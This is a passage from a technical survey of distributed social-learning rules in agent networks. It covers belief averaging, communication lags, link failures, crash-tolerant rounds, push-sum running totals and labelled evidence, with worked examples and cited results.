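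Learning is now faster when influence is spread evenly. In a star of 1,000 agents, each outer agent has an influence of 1/1,998, compared with 1/1,000 for each agent in a ring of the same size, so a ring of equally good experts learns about twice as fast as the star. This difference is small compared with the factor of 500 for a single informed agent.

### Surer or more often right

Both results concern how fast agents become confident. The error exponent, which measures how fast their probability of error falls, leads to different advice. With Gaussian signals and agents ranked by how well informed they are, putting a better-informed agent at the centre of the star makes agents confident sooner, but the error exponent is 0.223, compared with 0.225 when the least informed agent is there. Giving all three agents equal influence would raise the exponent to 0.25, which a central observer also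 achieves. Placement matters even less for the specialised experts, because all the evidence against a given false state comes from one agent, and changing that agent's influence scales the evidence and its fluctuations by the same factor.

In *Optimal Aggregation Strategies for Social Learning over Graphs*, Hu, Bordignon and colleagues (2022) prove a corresponding result for a variant of geometric averaging in which agents gradually discount old evidence. The agents' error probability levels off above zero, and the error exponent measures how fast that level drops as the discounting gets weaker. If all agents know the correct distributions of their signals, equal influence gives the best exponent, however much the signals differ in informativeness. In a simulated task with ten agents, the exponent was 0.045 with equal influence and between 0.033 and 0.039 with five sets of weights that made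 influence unequal.

The log-odds a signal adds already reflect its quality, so giving well-informed agents extra influence counts quality twice. The exception is an agent that overrates its evidence. Hu and colleagues find that if an agent's measurements contain noise it doesn't know about, with the same variance as the noise it allows for, it should have half the influence of an agent without the unknown noise.

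### What a slow link costs

With a lag, the concentration rate is $\sum_j v_jh_j(\theta)$ divided by one plus the mean lag. The mean lag depends only on influence, trust weights and the individual lags, not on where the informed agents sit, so the arrangement that is fastest without a lag is also fastest with one.

A slow link therefore also reduces the rate of learning by the same amount whoever is sending. In the star, a lag of four on the link from one outer agent to the centre adds $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot4=\tfrac12$ to the mean lag. This cuts the rate by a third, whether the sender is one of the better-informed agents, the least informed one, or an agent with no evidence at all. The message contains the sender's whole belief, most of which comes from other agents. When it arrives four periods late, it lacks four periods of growth in the whole group's log-odds, not just four of the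 sender's own signals.

If agents pass on labelled signals instead, a late message holds back only the newest signals, and the resulting loss is the informativeness-weighted delay derived by Carpentiero and colleagues. In the star with Gaussian signals, the slow link adds 1.6 periods to the centre's weighted delay if the sender accounts for 0.4 of the group's total informativeness of 1, 0.8 periods if the sender accounts for 0.2, and nothing if the sender has no evidence.

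However, an uninformed agent may be the only connection between two informed ones. If the centre of the star had no evidence, a slow link from the centre to one outer agent would still delay the other outer agent's signals. A slow link from an uninformed agent is harmless only if no informative signals have to pass through it.

Distance also matters under some rules that exchange beliefs. *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) studies a rule under which one agent with much better signals than the rest determines how fast everyone learns. It recommends placing this agent at the centre, but measures centrality by distances in the network, such as the distance to the farthest agent.

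### Listening less to a slow neighbour

Agents who exchange beliefs can reduce the cost of a slow link by changing their trust weights. Let $b$ be the weight agent 1 gives agent 2 in the two-agent example, $c$ the weight agent 2 gives agent 1, and $d$ the lag on both links. Agent 1 then has influence $c/(b+c)$, the mean lag is $2bcd/(b+c)$, and both agents learn at the rate

$$r=\frac{0.2\,c}{b+c+2bcd}.$$

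With a lag of four and both weights at 0.5, the rate is 0.033. If agent 1 cuts its weight on agent 2 to 0.1, the rate returns to 0.1, its level before the lag. Agent 1's influence rises from 1/2 to 5/6, which multiplies the rate by 1.67. The mean lag falls from 2 to 0.67, which multiplies the rate by another 1.8.

Changing agent 2's weight helps much less. If agent 1 keeps its weight at 0.5 and agent 2 drops its own belief to copy agent 1's messages, the rate rises only from 0.033 to 0.036. The rate is low mostly because the informed agent averages its fresh belief with an old, uninformed one.

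The new weights also make both agents more accurate. The last two columns of the table show how many periods each agent ends up behind someone who weights all measurements equally.

| Agent 1's weight on agent 2 | Agent 2's weight on agent 1 | Rate, no lag | Rate, lag of four | Agent 1's delay, lag of four | Agent 2's delay, lag of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 44 | 24 |
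| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 10 | 6 |

No rule could bring agent 2's delay below five periods, so when the weight on agent 1's side is 0.1, averaging delays agent 2 by only one period more than necessary.

### What an agent must know

Agent 1 can safely cut its weight on agent 2 because agent 2 has no evidence. If agent 2 made all the measurements, the same cut would lower the group's learning rate from 0.033 to 0.02. If there were two false states, one that only agent 1 could detect and one that only agent 2 could detect, the group would rule out the first at a rate of 0.1 and the second at 0.02, so it would take longer to become sure of the truth than before the cut.

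An agent can measure the lag if messages carry timestamps, but finding out who has the evidence is harder. Agents in these models know the likelihoods of their own signals but not of their neighbours' signals, and a neighbour's confident belief may rest entirely on what it heard from others. How informative an agent's signals are also depends on the true state, which the agents are trying to learn. An agent's influence depends on everyone's weights, so no agent can work out its own influence from its neighbourhood alone.

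Hu and colleagues describe a simple way for a designer to give each agent the influence it should have, provided that all links run both ways and every agent also listens to itself. Each agent gives every neighbour a weight equal to the influence that neighbour should have, and keeps the remaining weight for itself. Hu and colleagues know of no general method for networks with one-way links.

This recipe ignores the lag. It sets the weights $b$ and $c$ to 1/6 and 5/6 to give agents 1 and 2 influences of 5/6 and 1/6. With a lag of four, the group then learns at a rate of 0.079. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 produce the same influences, but the group learns faster, at a rate of 0.1. When all agents reduce their weights on others by the same proportion, their influences stay the same and the mean lag falls by that proportion.

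Agents can do this without knowing who has the evidence, as the last row of the table shows, but news then spreads more slowly. With both weights at 0.1, agent 2 needs 14 periods to reach agent 1's current log-odds, compared with six when both weights are 0.5.

### Fifty agents, five of them experts

Carpentiero and colleagues tested how much an agent's distance from experts matters. Their experiment has 50 agents and three equally likely states. Forty-five agents can tell the first state from the other two but cannot tell the second from the third. The other five, the experts, can tell all three apart. The researchers compared one of the 45, agent 1, with a central observer in two networks, assuming that all agents use the best possible rule. The experts are relatively far from agent 1 in one network and are its direct neighbours in the other.

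In 10,000 simulated runs, agent 1 lost more accuracy relative to the observer when the experts were far away. The theoretical formula predicted the results well in both networks.

With the distributions used in the experiment, the second and third states are the hardest pair to tell apart, with an error exponent of about 0.23 for all five experts together. The exponent for the first and second states is about 0.29, because all 50 agents contribute a little. Confusion between the second and third states therefore eventually accounts for nearly all errors, and only the distances to the five experts matter. Moving all five experts one step further from agent 1 raises its long-run probability of error by about 26%. If all five are its neighbours, it eventually errs no more often than the observer, however far away the other agents are. These long-run results take a while to appear because the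 two exponents are close.

Under geometric averaging, being close to the experts would not help agent 1 become sure faster in the long run, because all agents learn at the same long-run rate. The experts' neighbours are only a fixed number of periods ahead of the others.

### When agents use different rules

In all the examples so far, every agent combines beliefs in the same way. Oukaci and colleagues let each agent use its own averaging rule and change it over time, as long as nobody chooses rules at random. In their model, messages arrive on time and each agent keeps the same neighbours.

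The paper characterises a rule by its trust weights and its *curvature*, which measures which neighbours an agent leans towards when they disagree about a state. The agent leans towards those who find the state most likely if the curvature is positive, and towards those who find it least likely if the curvature is negative. For power means, the curvature equals the exponent $\xi$, so it is positive for the arithmetic mean and negative for the harmonic mean.

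Oukaci and colleagues prove that all agents learn the truth under some familiar conditions: the network is strongly connected, some agent can detect each false state, and weights on others, if they fade, shrink more slowly than $1/t$. The theorem also has three further conditions:

- An agent's belief in a state rises when a neighbour's does, only the relative size of beliefs matters, and the curvature stays between −1 and 1. Otherwise a single extreme opinion could take over.
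- Signals are independent across agents, and every signal is possible in every state.
- All agents start with a positive belief in every state.

The proof uses independence across agents only once, and the researchers suspect that the theorem holds without it.

They also derive a ceiling on the rate for all these rules. An average never exceeds its largest term, so in each period the highest log-odds in the group can rise by no more than the largest amount that any agent's signal adds. The ceiling is the expected value of this largest amount. If we apply the same reasoning to the two-agent example, the ceiling is about 0.36. This is far above the 0.2 that agent 1 achieves alone, because the calculation leaves out every measurement that favours the false state. The researchers expect that the ceiling can be lowered.

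This ceiling on how fast a group can learn applies only to averaging, although they conclude that no form of social interaction can exceed it. For ten agents with independent Gaussian signals and an informativeness of 0.2 each, the ceiling is about 1.17, but agents who pass on labelled signals and add them up gain 2 per period.

### Following the best or waiting for the worst

The curvature of the rules determines whether the well-informed or the badly informed agents control how fast the network learns. Under harmonic averaging, an agent's combined belief in a false state is at most a neighbour's belief divided by the weight on that neighbour, so if the neighbour's belief falls towards zero, the agent's does too. Under arithmetic averaging, by contrast, an agent's belief cannot fall far below that of any neighbour, as the example of the stubborn agent showed.

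These limits extend along chains of neighbours. If a chain of rules with negative curvature connects an agent to an expert, the agent's learning rate is at least the rate the expert could reach alone, minus a correction. If a chain of rules with positive curvature connects an agent to a badly informed one, the agent's learning rate is at most the rate the badly informed agent could reach alone, plus a correction. The corrections depend on how much weight agents give to others in the long run. If agents permanently give half their weight to others, the correction is at least 0.69. In the two-agent example, this would make the lower limit negative and therefore uninformative.

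If agents' attention to others fades to zero, the corrections vanish. Under harmonic averaging, every agent then rules out each false state at least as fast as the agent best informed about it could alone. Under arithmetic averaging, no agent rules it out faster than the worst informed agent could alone, so if even one agent has no evidence against a false state, the whole network rules it out more slowly than exponentially.

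Suppose an uninformed agent uses the arithmetic rule and gives its neighbours a total weight of $1/\sqrt t$ in period $t$. Its belief in the false state can then fall by at most the fraction $1/\sqrt t$ in that period, and only to about $\exp(-2\sqrt t)$ over $t$ periods. A hundred times as many periods therefore multiply the log-odds against the false state by at most about ten. Everyone who listens to this agent also takes on some of its remaining belief in the false state.

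An uninformed agent alone does not cause this. Learning stays exponential under the arithmetic rule if the weights are constant, and under the geometric rule even if the weights fade in this way.

Oukaci and colleagues illustrate their results with a committee that assesses a project. Two engineers can detect only technical flaws, two economists can detect only excessive costs, and two managers have weak evidence about both. The engineers and economists have an informativeness of 0.339 against the false state they can detect, while the managers have 0.020 against each false state. If all six use geometric averaging with equal influence, they rule out each false state at a rate of 0.12. With harmonic averaging and fading attention, the guaranteed long-run rate is 0.339, almost three times as high.

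In the simulations, members received new evidence throughout, and in some scenarios they all switched to harmonic averaging at a meeting in period 10. In 300 runs of each scenario, doubt disappeared faster with the meeting, whichever rules the members had used before. Without a meeting, doubt disappeared faster in a committee where engineers used the harmonic rule, economists the geometric and managers the arithmetic than in one where everyone used the geometric rule.

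The committee shows only that harmonic averaging makes agents sure sooner. The paper does not compare how often the rules pick the wrong state. The similar rule based on the lowest belief among neighbours picks the wrong state more often than geometric averaging does.

Fading attention should also reduce how much a fixed lag slows learning, although the paper does not consider lags. Under geometric averaging, the mean lag shrinks as the weights on others shrink. With a lag of four and weights of 0.01 on each other, the two agents in the running example would learn at a rate of 0.096, close to the 0.1 they reach without a lag. But agent 2 would then be 104 periods behind agent 1.

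## Lags that vary, grow or never end

Real lags are rarely fixed. A link may be fast one day and slow the next, slow down as traffic builds up, or fail without anyone noticing. Under geometric averaging, agents who receive steady evidence keep learning as long as they eventually replace every old message with a newer one. But if the lag keeps growing, learning can become too slow to be of much practical use.

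### Four lags, four speeds

Take two agents who, unlike those in the running example, are equally well informed. Each has an informativeness of 0.1 and gives half its weight to its own belief and half to an old belief of the other's. If both start at even odds, their expected log-odds are always equal, and one equation describes them both:

$$x(t+1)=\tfrac12\,x(t)+\tfrac12\,x\big(t-d(t)\big)+0.1,$$

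where $d(t)$ is the lag in period $t$. The table compares four kinds of lag, rounded down to whole periods, with no lag at all. These are worked examples, not published results.

| Lag in period $t$ | Growth of log-odds | Expected log-odds after 1,000 periods | Periods needed to reach 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | linear | 100 | 46 |
| 4 | linear | 33 | 136 |
| $\sqrt t$ | like $\sqrt t$ | 10.6 | about 240 |
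| $t/2$ | like $\log t$ | 1.8 | about 16 million |
| $t$ (belief frozen at the start) | stops at 0.2 | 0.2 | never |

With a lag of four, the mean lag is 2, and the formula for fixed lags gives growth of 0.033 per period. If the lag varies but never exceeds four, long-run growth is at least this fast, because old messages never slow the agents more than they would under a fixed lag of four.

A lag with no upper limit can be just as harmless. If each message gets through with a probability of one in five, and the receiver otherwise reuses the last one that arrived, the lag is four periods on average and the expected log-odds again grow by 0.033 per period. Long runs of losses occur too rarely to change that rate.

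Learning is slower if the lag keeps growing. A lag that grows like the square root of time changes little from one period to the next, so the fixed-lag formula still works with the current lag. The log-odds grow by about $0.1/(1+\sqrt t/2)$ per period, which adds up to roughly $0.4\sqrt t$, less a correction that grows much more slowly. By period 1,000, the lag is 31 periods and the log-odds grow by only 0.006 per period.

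If the lag is half the elapsed time, the old message changes so slowly that each agent's log-odds $x$ have time to settle around it. Setting $x=\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12 x_{\text{old}}+0.1$, where $x_{\text{old}}$ is the log-odds at half the present time, gives $x=x_{\text{old}}+0.2$. The log-odds therefore rise by about 0.2 each time the elapsed time doubles, and belief in the false state falls only like $t^{-0.29}$ instead of exponentially.

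These are averages, and with a lag this long the noise matters too. If the signals are Gaussian, each doubling of time adds fresh noise along with the 0.2 of evidence, and the probability that an agent favours the false state also falls like a small power of time. The sum of these probabilities over all periods is infinite, so the expected number of periods in which the agent is wrong is infinite, although such periods make up a shrinking share of the total.

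In the last case, each agent always averages its belief with the other's starting belief. The equation becomes $x=\tfrac12x+0.1$, so $x$ settles at 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% belief in the truth. With Gaussian signals, each agent still favours the false state about 35% of the time, however much evidence it receives.

### When old information disappears

Lags that never end differ from those that vary or grow because the agents keep using some message forever. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) rules this out by requiring that $t-d(t)$ go to infinity, where $d(t)$ is the lag. The lag may grow without limit, but the period in which the agents' latest usable message was sent must keep moving forward. The paper's examples include wireless networks in which each phone adjusts its transmission power using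 old information about the others.

Under this condition, the expected log-odds of the two agents grow without bound. Suppose both are at least $m$ from some period on. Eventually, the agents use only messages sent after that period. Each agent then repeatedly averages its own log-odds with a number no smaller than $m$ and adds 0.1, which pushes its log-odds towards $m+0.2$ or higher. Once both agents have passed $m+0.1$, the same argument applies with $m+0.1$ in place of $m$. The argument also works in any strongly connected network where someone has evidence against the false state, although the evidence may need several rounds of messages to reach everyone.

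With a long lag, the agents gain about 0.2 each time they replace all their old information. If the lag is half the elapsed time, they do this about ten times in 1,000 periods. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues also mention a lag of $t-\ln(t+1)$, which satisfies the condition but leaves agents in period 1,000 using messages from around period 7. In the two-agent model, this lag gives expected log-odds of about 0.6 after 1,000 periods and 0.7 after a million. Both agents would eventually become very confident on average, but only after an impractically long time.

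The theorems of Feyzmahdavian and colleagues concern quantities that shrink to zero, such as an agent's belief in a false state under arithmetic averaging. They show that a large class of systems that converge without a lag also converge with any lag that meets the condition. For linear systems, convergence stays exponential if the lag is bounded. If the lag can grow but never exceeds a fixed share of the elapsed time, these systems converge at least as fast as a negative power of time.

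The result applies, for example, when agent 1's signals reveal the state and agent 2 has no evidence. Without a lag, belief in the false state falls by 19% per period under the arithmetic rule with its original timing. If the lag is half the elapsed time, this belief falls only like $1/\sqrt t$, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many periods.

Agents who receive no new evidence may never agree, even if they keep replacing old information. *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* gives an example with two agents who start with the values 0 and 1. They exchange messages only at certain times, and between exchanges each repeatedly averages its value with the last message it received. After three such steps, the first agent has moved to 0.875 and the second to 0.125, so they have almost swapped places. If there are always three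 steps between exchanges, the gap shrinks by a quarter each time and eventually disappears. If the number of steps grows from three to four to five and so on, each swap is more complete than the last, and 58% of the original gap remains permanently.

### Messages that never refresh

When a neighbour's messages stop, the receiver averages its belief with a constant, as it would if the neighbour were a stubborn agent that ignores all evidence. The neighbour may still be learning well, but the receiver gets none of what it learns.

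A single link that stops delivering new messages can limit learning across a whole group. If only agent 1's incoming messages freeze at even odds, agent 1 ends up around 0.2. Agent 2 still receives fresh messages from agent 1, but it ends up around 0.4 because it keeps averaging with agent 1, which cannot make progress. In a larger strongly connected network, everyone listens, directly or through others, to the agent that receives the frozen message, so nobody's expected log-odds can grow forever.

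The damage depends on when the link fails. If the agents exchange messages without a lag for 100 periods, they reach log-odds of about 10. If both links then fail permanently, each agent's log-odds stay close to 10.2, so it is nearly certain of the truth but can never become more certain. If the last message had favoured the false state, the agent would have remained close to that error instead.

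The agents would do better to ignore a silent neighbour and give its weight to their own current beliefs. In the symmetric example, each would then keep gaining 0.1 per period alone. When only one message in five arrives, agents who skip the missing messages also gain 0.1 per period, compared with 0.033 if they reuse the last one they received.

The thesis draws a similar distinction for agents without new evidence. If contact always runs both ways and never stops for good, they reach agreement even if the waits between contacts grow without limit, as long as the age of the values they use stays bounded. If that age also grows without limit, they may fail to agree.

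### Waiting for the right round

Ignoring silent neighbours raises a practical problem because an agent cannot tell whether a neighbour has stopped working or its message is slow. Su and Vaidya (2018), in *Asynchronous Distributed Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Crash Failures*, design a rule for this situation. Messages may take any finite time to arrive, and up to $f$ agents may crash and then send nothing more.

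Agents work in numbered rounds. In each round, an agent goes through three steps:

1. It sends its belief from the end of the previous round to everyone who listens to it, labelled with the number of the current round.
2. It waits until it has received a new signal of its own and messages with the current round number from all but $f$ of the neighbours it listens to.
3. It takes the geometric average of those beliefs and its own, with equal weights, and updates on its signal by Bayes' rule.

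An agent can wait to hear from all but $f$ of its neighbours in each round. If it waited for more, $f$ crashed neighbours could keep it waiting forever. But an agent that waits for only this many may move on without a neighbour that is working but slow. Since this can happen in every round, the group must be able to learn even if each agent never hears from some $f$ of its neighbours.

Su and Vaidya turn this requirement into two conditions on every network that can remain after removing up to $f$ incoming links from each agent, and then up to $f$ agents that nobody listens to any more. First, the remaining network must contain exactly one *source component*, a group whose members can all reach one another and hear nobody outside the group. Otherwise two groups could each go on learning without ever hearing from the other. Second, for every pair of states, someone in the source component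 must have signals that can distinguish the two. If both conditions hold, all agents that do not crash learn the truth with probability one. Su and Vaidya also show that the conditions cannot be weakened.

The conditions are simple if all $n$ agents hear each other. A source component must have at least $n-f$ members, so there can be only one if $n$ is greater than $2f$. For each pair of states, at least $f+1$ agents must be able to tell them apart, because any $f$ agents may go unheard. Three agents can therefore cope with one crash if, for each pair of states, at least two of them can tell the states apart. Two agents cannot cope with one crash, because each would wait for none of its neighbours and the uninformed agent might never hear the informed one.

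An agent uses the round numbers to combine only beliefs from the end of the same round, however long the messages took, and ignores any message that arrives after it has finished that round. It also stops using the last belief of a crashed agent, which a receiver might keep using for ever under ordinary averaging. Beliefs therefore follow the geometric rule from round to round without a lag, although the set of neighbours an agent hears from can change.

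The lag makes the rounds longer. Su and Vaidya prove a minimum learning rate per round, but a round has no maximum length, so their proof gives no minimum rate per unit of time. The minimum per round is also tiny. For three agents who all hear each other, at most one of whom may crash, it is less than $10^{-38}$ times the informativeness of the weakest possible source component. If the three are equally well informed, the actual rate per round is the informativeness of one agent.

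Su and Vaidya let agents use only one signal per round to keep the analysis simple, so long rounds slow learning. If neither of the two symmetric agents can crash and both links have a lag of four, a round takes five periods, and the agents use only one of every five signals. They gain 0.1 per round, or 0.02 per period, which is less than the 0.033 they gain by averaging stale beliefs. If they used all five signals, they would gain 0.5 per round, or 0.1 per period, the same as without a lag.

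The difference is even larger when the lag is half the elapsed time. Each round then takes twice as long as the one before, so 1,000 periods contain only about ten rounds. With the same lag in each case, the agents reach expected log-odds of about 1 if they use one signal per round and more than 50 if they use every signal, compared with 1.8 under ordinary averaging.

### Updating at random times

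Agents may also update at irregular times even when messages arrive instantly. In *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022) study agents who receive no new evidence and who each update at random times, on average once per unit of time. At each update, an agent replaces its opinion with the average of its neighbours' current opinions.

All opinions in a finite, strongly connected network still converge to a common value. If links run both ways and nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the expected time until opinions nearly agree grows at most like the square of the number of agents. This time grows much more slowly, like a power of the logarithm of that number, if the starting opinions are independent draws from the same distribution. In some networks with one-way links, the expected time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

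Random timing also makes the outcome a matter of chance. Suppose two agents with opinions 0 and 1 each listen only to the other. Whoever updates first copies the other's opinion, and both then hold it for good, so they agree on 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they always updated simultaneously, they would swap opinions forever.

Chance matters less in large networks without dominant members. Elboim and colleagues show that the variance of the final opinion is at most the largest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by the number of links. In a ring of 10,000 agents this bound is 0.0002, so the standard deviation is at most 0.014. In a star the centre has as many neighbours as there are links, so the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Chance can still matter there because many outer agents may copy the centre's starting opinion before the centre first updates.

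The order of updates should matter even less when evidence keeps arriving. It affects how much weight each signal receives, but the differences average out over many signals. This fits İnan and colleagues' finding that listening to one random neighbour per period leaves the concentration rate unchanged.

Irregular meetings need not slow learning by rational agents either. In *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021), agents observe their neighbours' actions when they meet. One pair might meet every day, another every Sunday and a third on a random day of each week. The paper's main result on the speed of learning still holds if the time between meetings has an upper limit and the schedule does not depend on the state or the signals.

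### Who speaks first

The order of speaking can do lasting damage when people have only one piece of evidence each and copy what others say. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) studies a population choosing between two answers. Each person has one private signal that is right with probability $1/2+\delta$. At first nobody has announced an answer. In each step, a person chosen at random announces the answer most of their neighbours currently give, and relies on their own signal only if there is a tie. People can speak many times and change their answers, but the answers always stop changing eventually.

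If everyone hears everyone, the whole population copies the first speaker. The second speaker hears one answer and repeats it, the third hears two identical answers and does the same, and so on, so nearly all signals stay private. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the population is wrong 40% of the time, whether it has ten members or a million. If all members of a large population instead announced their own signals at the same time, the majority would almost certainly be right.

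In a star, the population almost always reaches the right answer. Outer members who speak before the centre have heard nobody, so they announce their own signals. The centre then adopts the majority view, and everyone copies it. The centre could speak too early, but with 1,000 outer members, the probability that it speaks before ten of them have spoken is only about 1%.

In a large ring, most people end up with the right answer, but pockets of error almost always remain. Two neighbours with the same wrong signal may both speak before the people on either side of them. Each then always has at least one neighbour who agrees, and breaks any tie by following their own signal, so both stay wrong.

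Even if people have few neighbours on average, a large population with a dense core can settle on the wrong answer. Feldman and colleagues describe a network whose core members all hear each other, while everyone else hears just one core member. The core is 200 times as large as the group attached to each of its members. The first core member to speak can set the answer for everyone. Whatever the network's size, the probability that the whole population settles on the wrong answer is at least $1/6-\delta/3$, or about 13% if signals are right 60% of the time.

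The main theorem gives conditions under which the probability that the population reaches the right answer approaches one as the population grows. Nobody may have more than a fixed number of neighbours, and the network must be a good *expander*, meaning roughly that every large group has many links to the rest. The limit on neighbours keeps early announcements mostly independent, so a majority of them are right. Expansion then lets this majority persuade everyone else.

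The theorem offers only limited reassurance about real societies. It requires an expansion measure, which is smaller for better-connected networks, to be at most $\delta/6$. In large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours $d$, this measure cannot be much smaller than $2/\sqrt d$. With signals that are right 60% of the time, each person would need about 14,400 neighbours. The guaranteed probability of success also approaches one extremely slowly, since the shortfall shrinks like $1/(\ln\ln n)^2$ for $n$ people. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the star shows, so populations that don't meet them may still do well. Later papers, including *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees* (2019) and *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs* (2023), examine how many people end up with the right answer in other kinds of networks.

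These failures need not occur when agents keep receiving new evidence. Under geometric averaging, a misleading start eventually loses its effect as new signals come in. But new signals would not help Feldman and colleagues' population if its members still consulted their own signals only to break ties. Where everyone hears everyone, no ties occur after two people have spoken, so nobody would use the new signals.

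## Messages and rules that reduce the cost of lag

In the two-agent example, a lag of four cuts the speed of learning to a third, but only a small part of this loss is unavoidable. Agents can recover much of the rest by changing what they send or how they combine what they receive. These changes require more memory or traffic, or expose agents to more bad information.

### Running totals

Under geometric averaging, a message is a copy of a belief, and the copy ages on the way. Mojica-Nava and colleagues let agents hand over shares of their evidence instead. Each agent holds a stock of evidence $z_i$ and a second number, its mass $q_i$, which starts at one. Its log-odds are $z_i/q_i$. In every period in which it is awake, the agent divides both numbers into equal shares, one for itself and one for each agent that listens to it. If agent $i$ has $k_i$ listeners and the lags are fixed, this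 gives

$$z_i(t+1)=\frac{z_i(t)}{k_i+1}+\sum_j\frac{z_j(t-d_{ij})}{k_j+1}+y_i(t+1),$$

where the sum covers the agents that $i$ listens to. The mass follows the same equation without the signal term $y_i$. Engineers call this scheme push-sum.

Agents send a timestamped total of all the shares they have ever passed on, and the receiver subtracts the last total it received. A lost or delayed message then only postpones evidence, whereas losing a message that carried a single share would destroy that share. Suppose an agent passes on shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so it sends totals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If the second message is lost, the receiver subtracts 0.3 from 0.9 and gets 0.6, which includes the missing 0.2.

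With a lag of four in the two-agent example, messages in transit hold two thirds of both the evidence and the mass in the long run, so each agent's mass settles at 1/3. This mass measures how much the lag has diluted the evidence, and dividing the log-odds by it corrects for the dilution. The division triples the log-odds, so both agents gain 0.1 per period, as they would without a lag.

Mojica-Nava and colleagues prove that in any strongly connected network with bounded delays, every agent's log-odds grow at a rate equal to the group's average informativeness. In the three-agent star, this rate is 0.33 per period wherever the best-informed agents sit. The theorem also requires limits on the time between an agent's updates and on consecutive message losses. It assumes that messages on a link arrive in the order they were sent, and that every signal has a non-negligible probability under every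 state. The order of arrival should matter little in practice, because agents ignore any total older than the latest they have.

The gain is in confidence, not necessarily in accuracy. In the two-agent example, the stock $z_i$ follows the same equation as the log-odds under geometric averaging with a lag. Dividing $z_i$ by a positive number does not change its sign, so in every period each agent favours the same state as it would under plain averaging and errs just as often. Accuracy does improve in networks where influence is unequal, because running totals give every agent's signals the same long-run weight.

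The division can also make agents far too confident early on. With a lag of four, agent 1 gives away half its mass in every period and receives none back until period 5, so its mass has fallen to 1/16 by period 4. Its four measurements support log-odds of 0.8 on average, but dividing by such a small mass produces average log-odds of 6. The agent favours the false state at that point with a probability of about 30%, often with great confidence. In period 5 the first message arrives and the average log-odds drop to 0.7.

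### Sleeping agents and weak guarantees

The theorem's proof adds a signal for every agent in every period, but in the algorithm an agent uses a signal only when it wakes up. If signals that arrive during sleep are lost, an agent that is awake half the time contributes only half its informativeness. The stated rate holds if sleeping agents store the log-likelihoods of their signals and add them all when they wake.

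The difference could affect which state the group settles on. When no state fits everyone's signals exactly, the group looks for the best overall fit, and agents that sleep more would have less weight.

Mojica-Nava and colleagues simulated such a conflict with four agents and three states. Agents 1 and 4 would choose the first state on their own evidence and agent 2 the second, but the third fits the group's signals best. The researchers connected the agents in a star, a path and a cycle. In one setting, agents woke with a probability of 0.9 per period and links failed with a probability of 0.2; in the other, these probabilities were 0.5 and 0.1. All four agents settled on the third state in every case. When they slept more, they took longer to converge, and their beliefs swung more often even after converging. Uneven mass probably contributed to these swings, because an agent whose mass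 is temporarily low overreacts to its next signal. All agents had the same waking probability, so the simulations could not reveal a bias against agents that sleep more.

The theorem does not bound how long the group takes to learn. Its proof relies on an earlier result for agents that only average their starting values. That result limits how long disagreement can last, but the limit is very loose. For four agents and the smallest delays and failure limits the model allows, the bound on the error takes about $10^{44}$ periods to halve.

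Better estimates are available for some networks. Gerencsér and Kornyik (2026), in *On convergence rate bounds for Markovian push-sum algorithms*, derive a computable bound on convergence speed when a Markov chain determines who sends messages to whom in each period. They report that in earlier numerical work with independent transmissions, such bounds differed from the simulated speed by about a tenth. Their bound also covers only the averaging of starting values, so there is still no useful guarantee on how long agents with running totals need to learn from new signals.

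The algorithm also has practical drawbacks. An agent must know how many others listen to it, and must remember the last total from everyone it listens to. The totals grow with the square of time, because agents keep adding shares of log-odds that are themselves growing. The algorithm as written multiplies probabilities, so an ordinary computer would round the total for the false state to zero after about 170 periods, even in the two-agent example without a lag, unless it stored logarithms instead.

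### Labelled evidence

Running totals still mix everyone's evidence together. Carpentiero and colleagues describe a scheme that keeps each observation separate. In each period, an agent sends its neighbours its new observation and the observations it received in the previous period, each labelled with its source. A receiver can discard any observation it already has and combine the rest using Bayes' rule, so it counts no observation twice.

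An agent could use raw observations only if it knew how to interpret everyone else's signals. Carpentiero and colleagues instead let agents forward likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the source's observation under each state. The source calculates them from its own model, and the other agents only have to multiply them. This also keeps the raw observations private, although the likelihoods may reveal something about the data.

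Either version has the lowest probability of error possible on the network. A fixed lag delays evidence without reducing its weight. In the two-agent example, both agents' log-odds grow by 0.2 per period, twice the rate under averaging even when averaging has no lag. With a lag of four, agent 1 takes 23 periods on average to reach log-odds of 4.6, and agent 2 takes 28.

Labelled messages can get longer as the group grows, because one may have to carry up to $m$ numbers for each of $n$ agents, where $m$ is the number of states. A belief over those states takes only $m$ numbers, however many agents contributed to it. With 1,000 agents and four states, a labelled message may need up to 4,000 numbers instead of four.

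Agents on unreliable links could combine labels with running totals. Because evidence from one source adds up, an agent can keep one total for each source, marked with the latest period it covers, and replace it when a newer total arrives. The newer total includes the evidence from any lost messages, and each agent's memory stays at about $nm$ numbers. If signals are correlated across agents, adding them up overstates the evidence, and agents cannot detect the correlation from labels alone.

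Carpentiero and colleagues suggest looking for rules under which agents send more than a belief but less than everyone's evidence. They leave open how accurate agents can be for a given amount of traffic.

*Communication-efficient Distributed Cooperative Learning with Compressed Beliefs* (Toghani and Uribe, 2021) reduces the amount of data agents send when they share beliefs. Neighbours keep an approximate copy of an agent's belief, and the agent sends only a compressed correction, such as the few entries that have changed most. Later corrections can include whatever was left out. Agents still learn exponentially fast, and in simulations this reduced traffic to between 5% and 10% of the original. But all agents must exchange messages in step. A lost correction would also leave a neighbour with the wrong copy, a problem that losing a running total does not cause.

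### When to stop waiting

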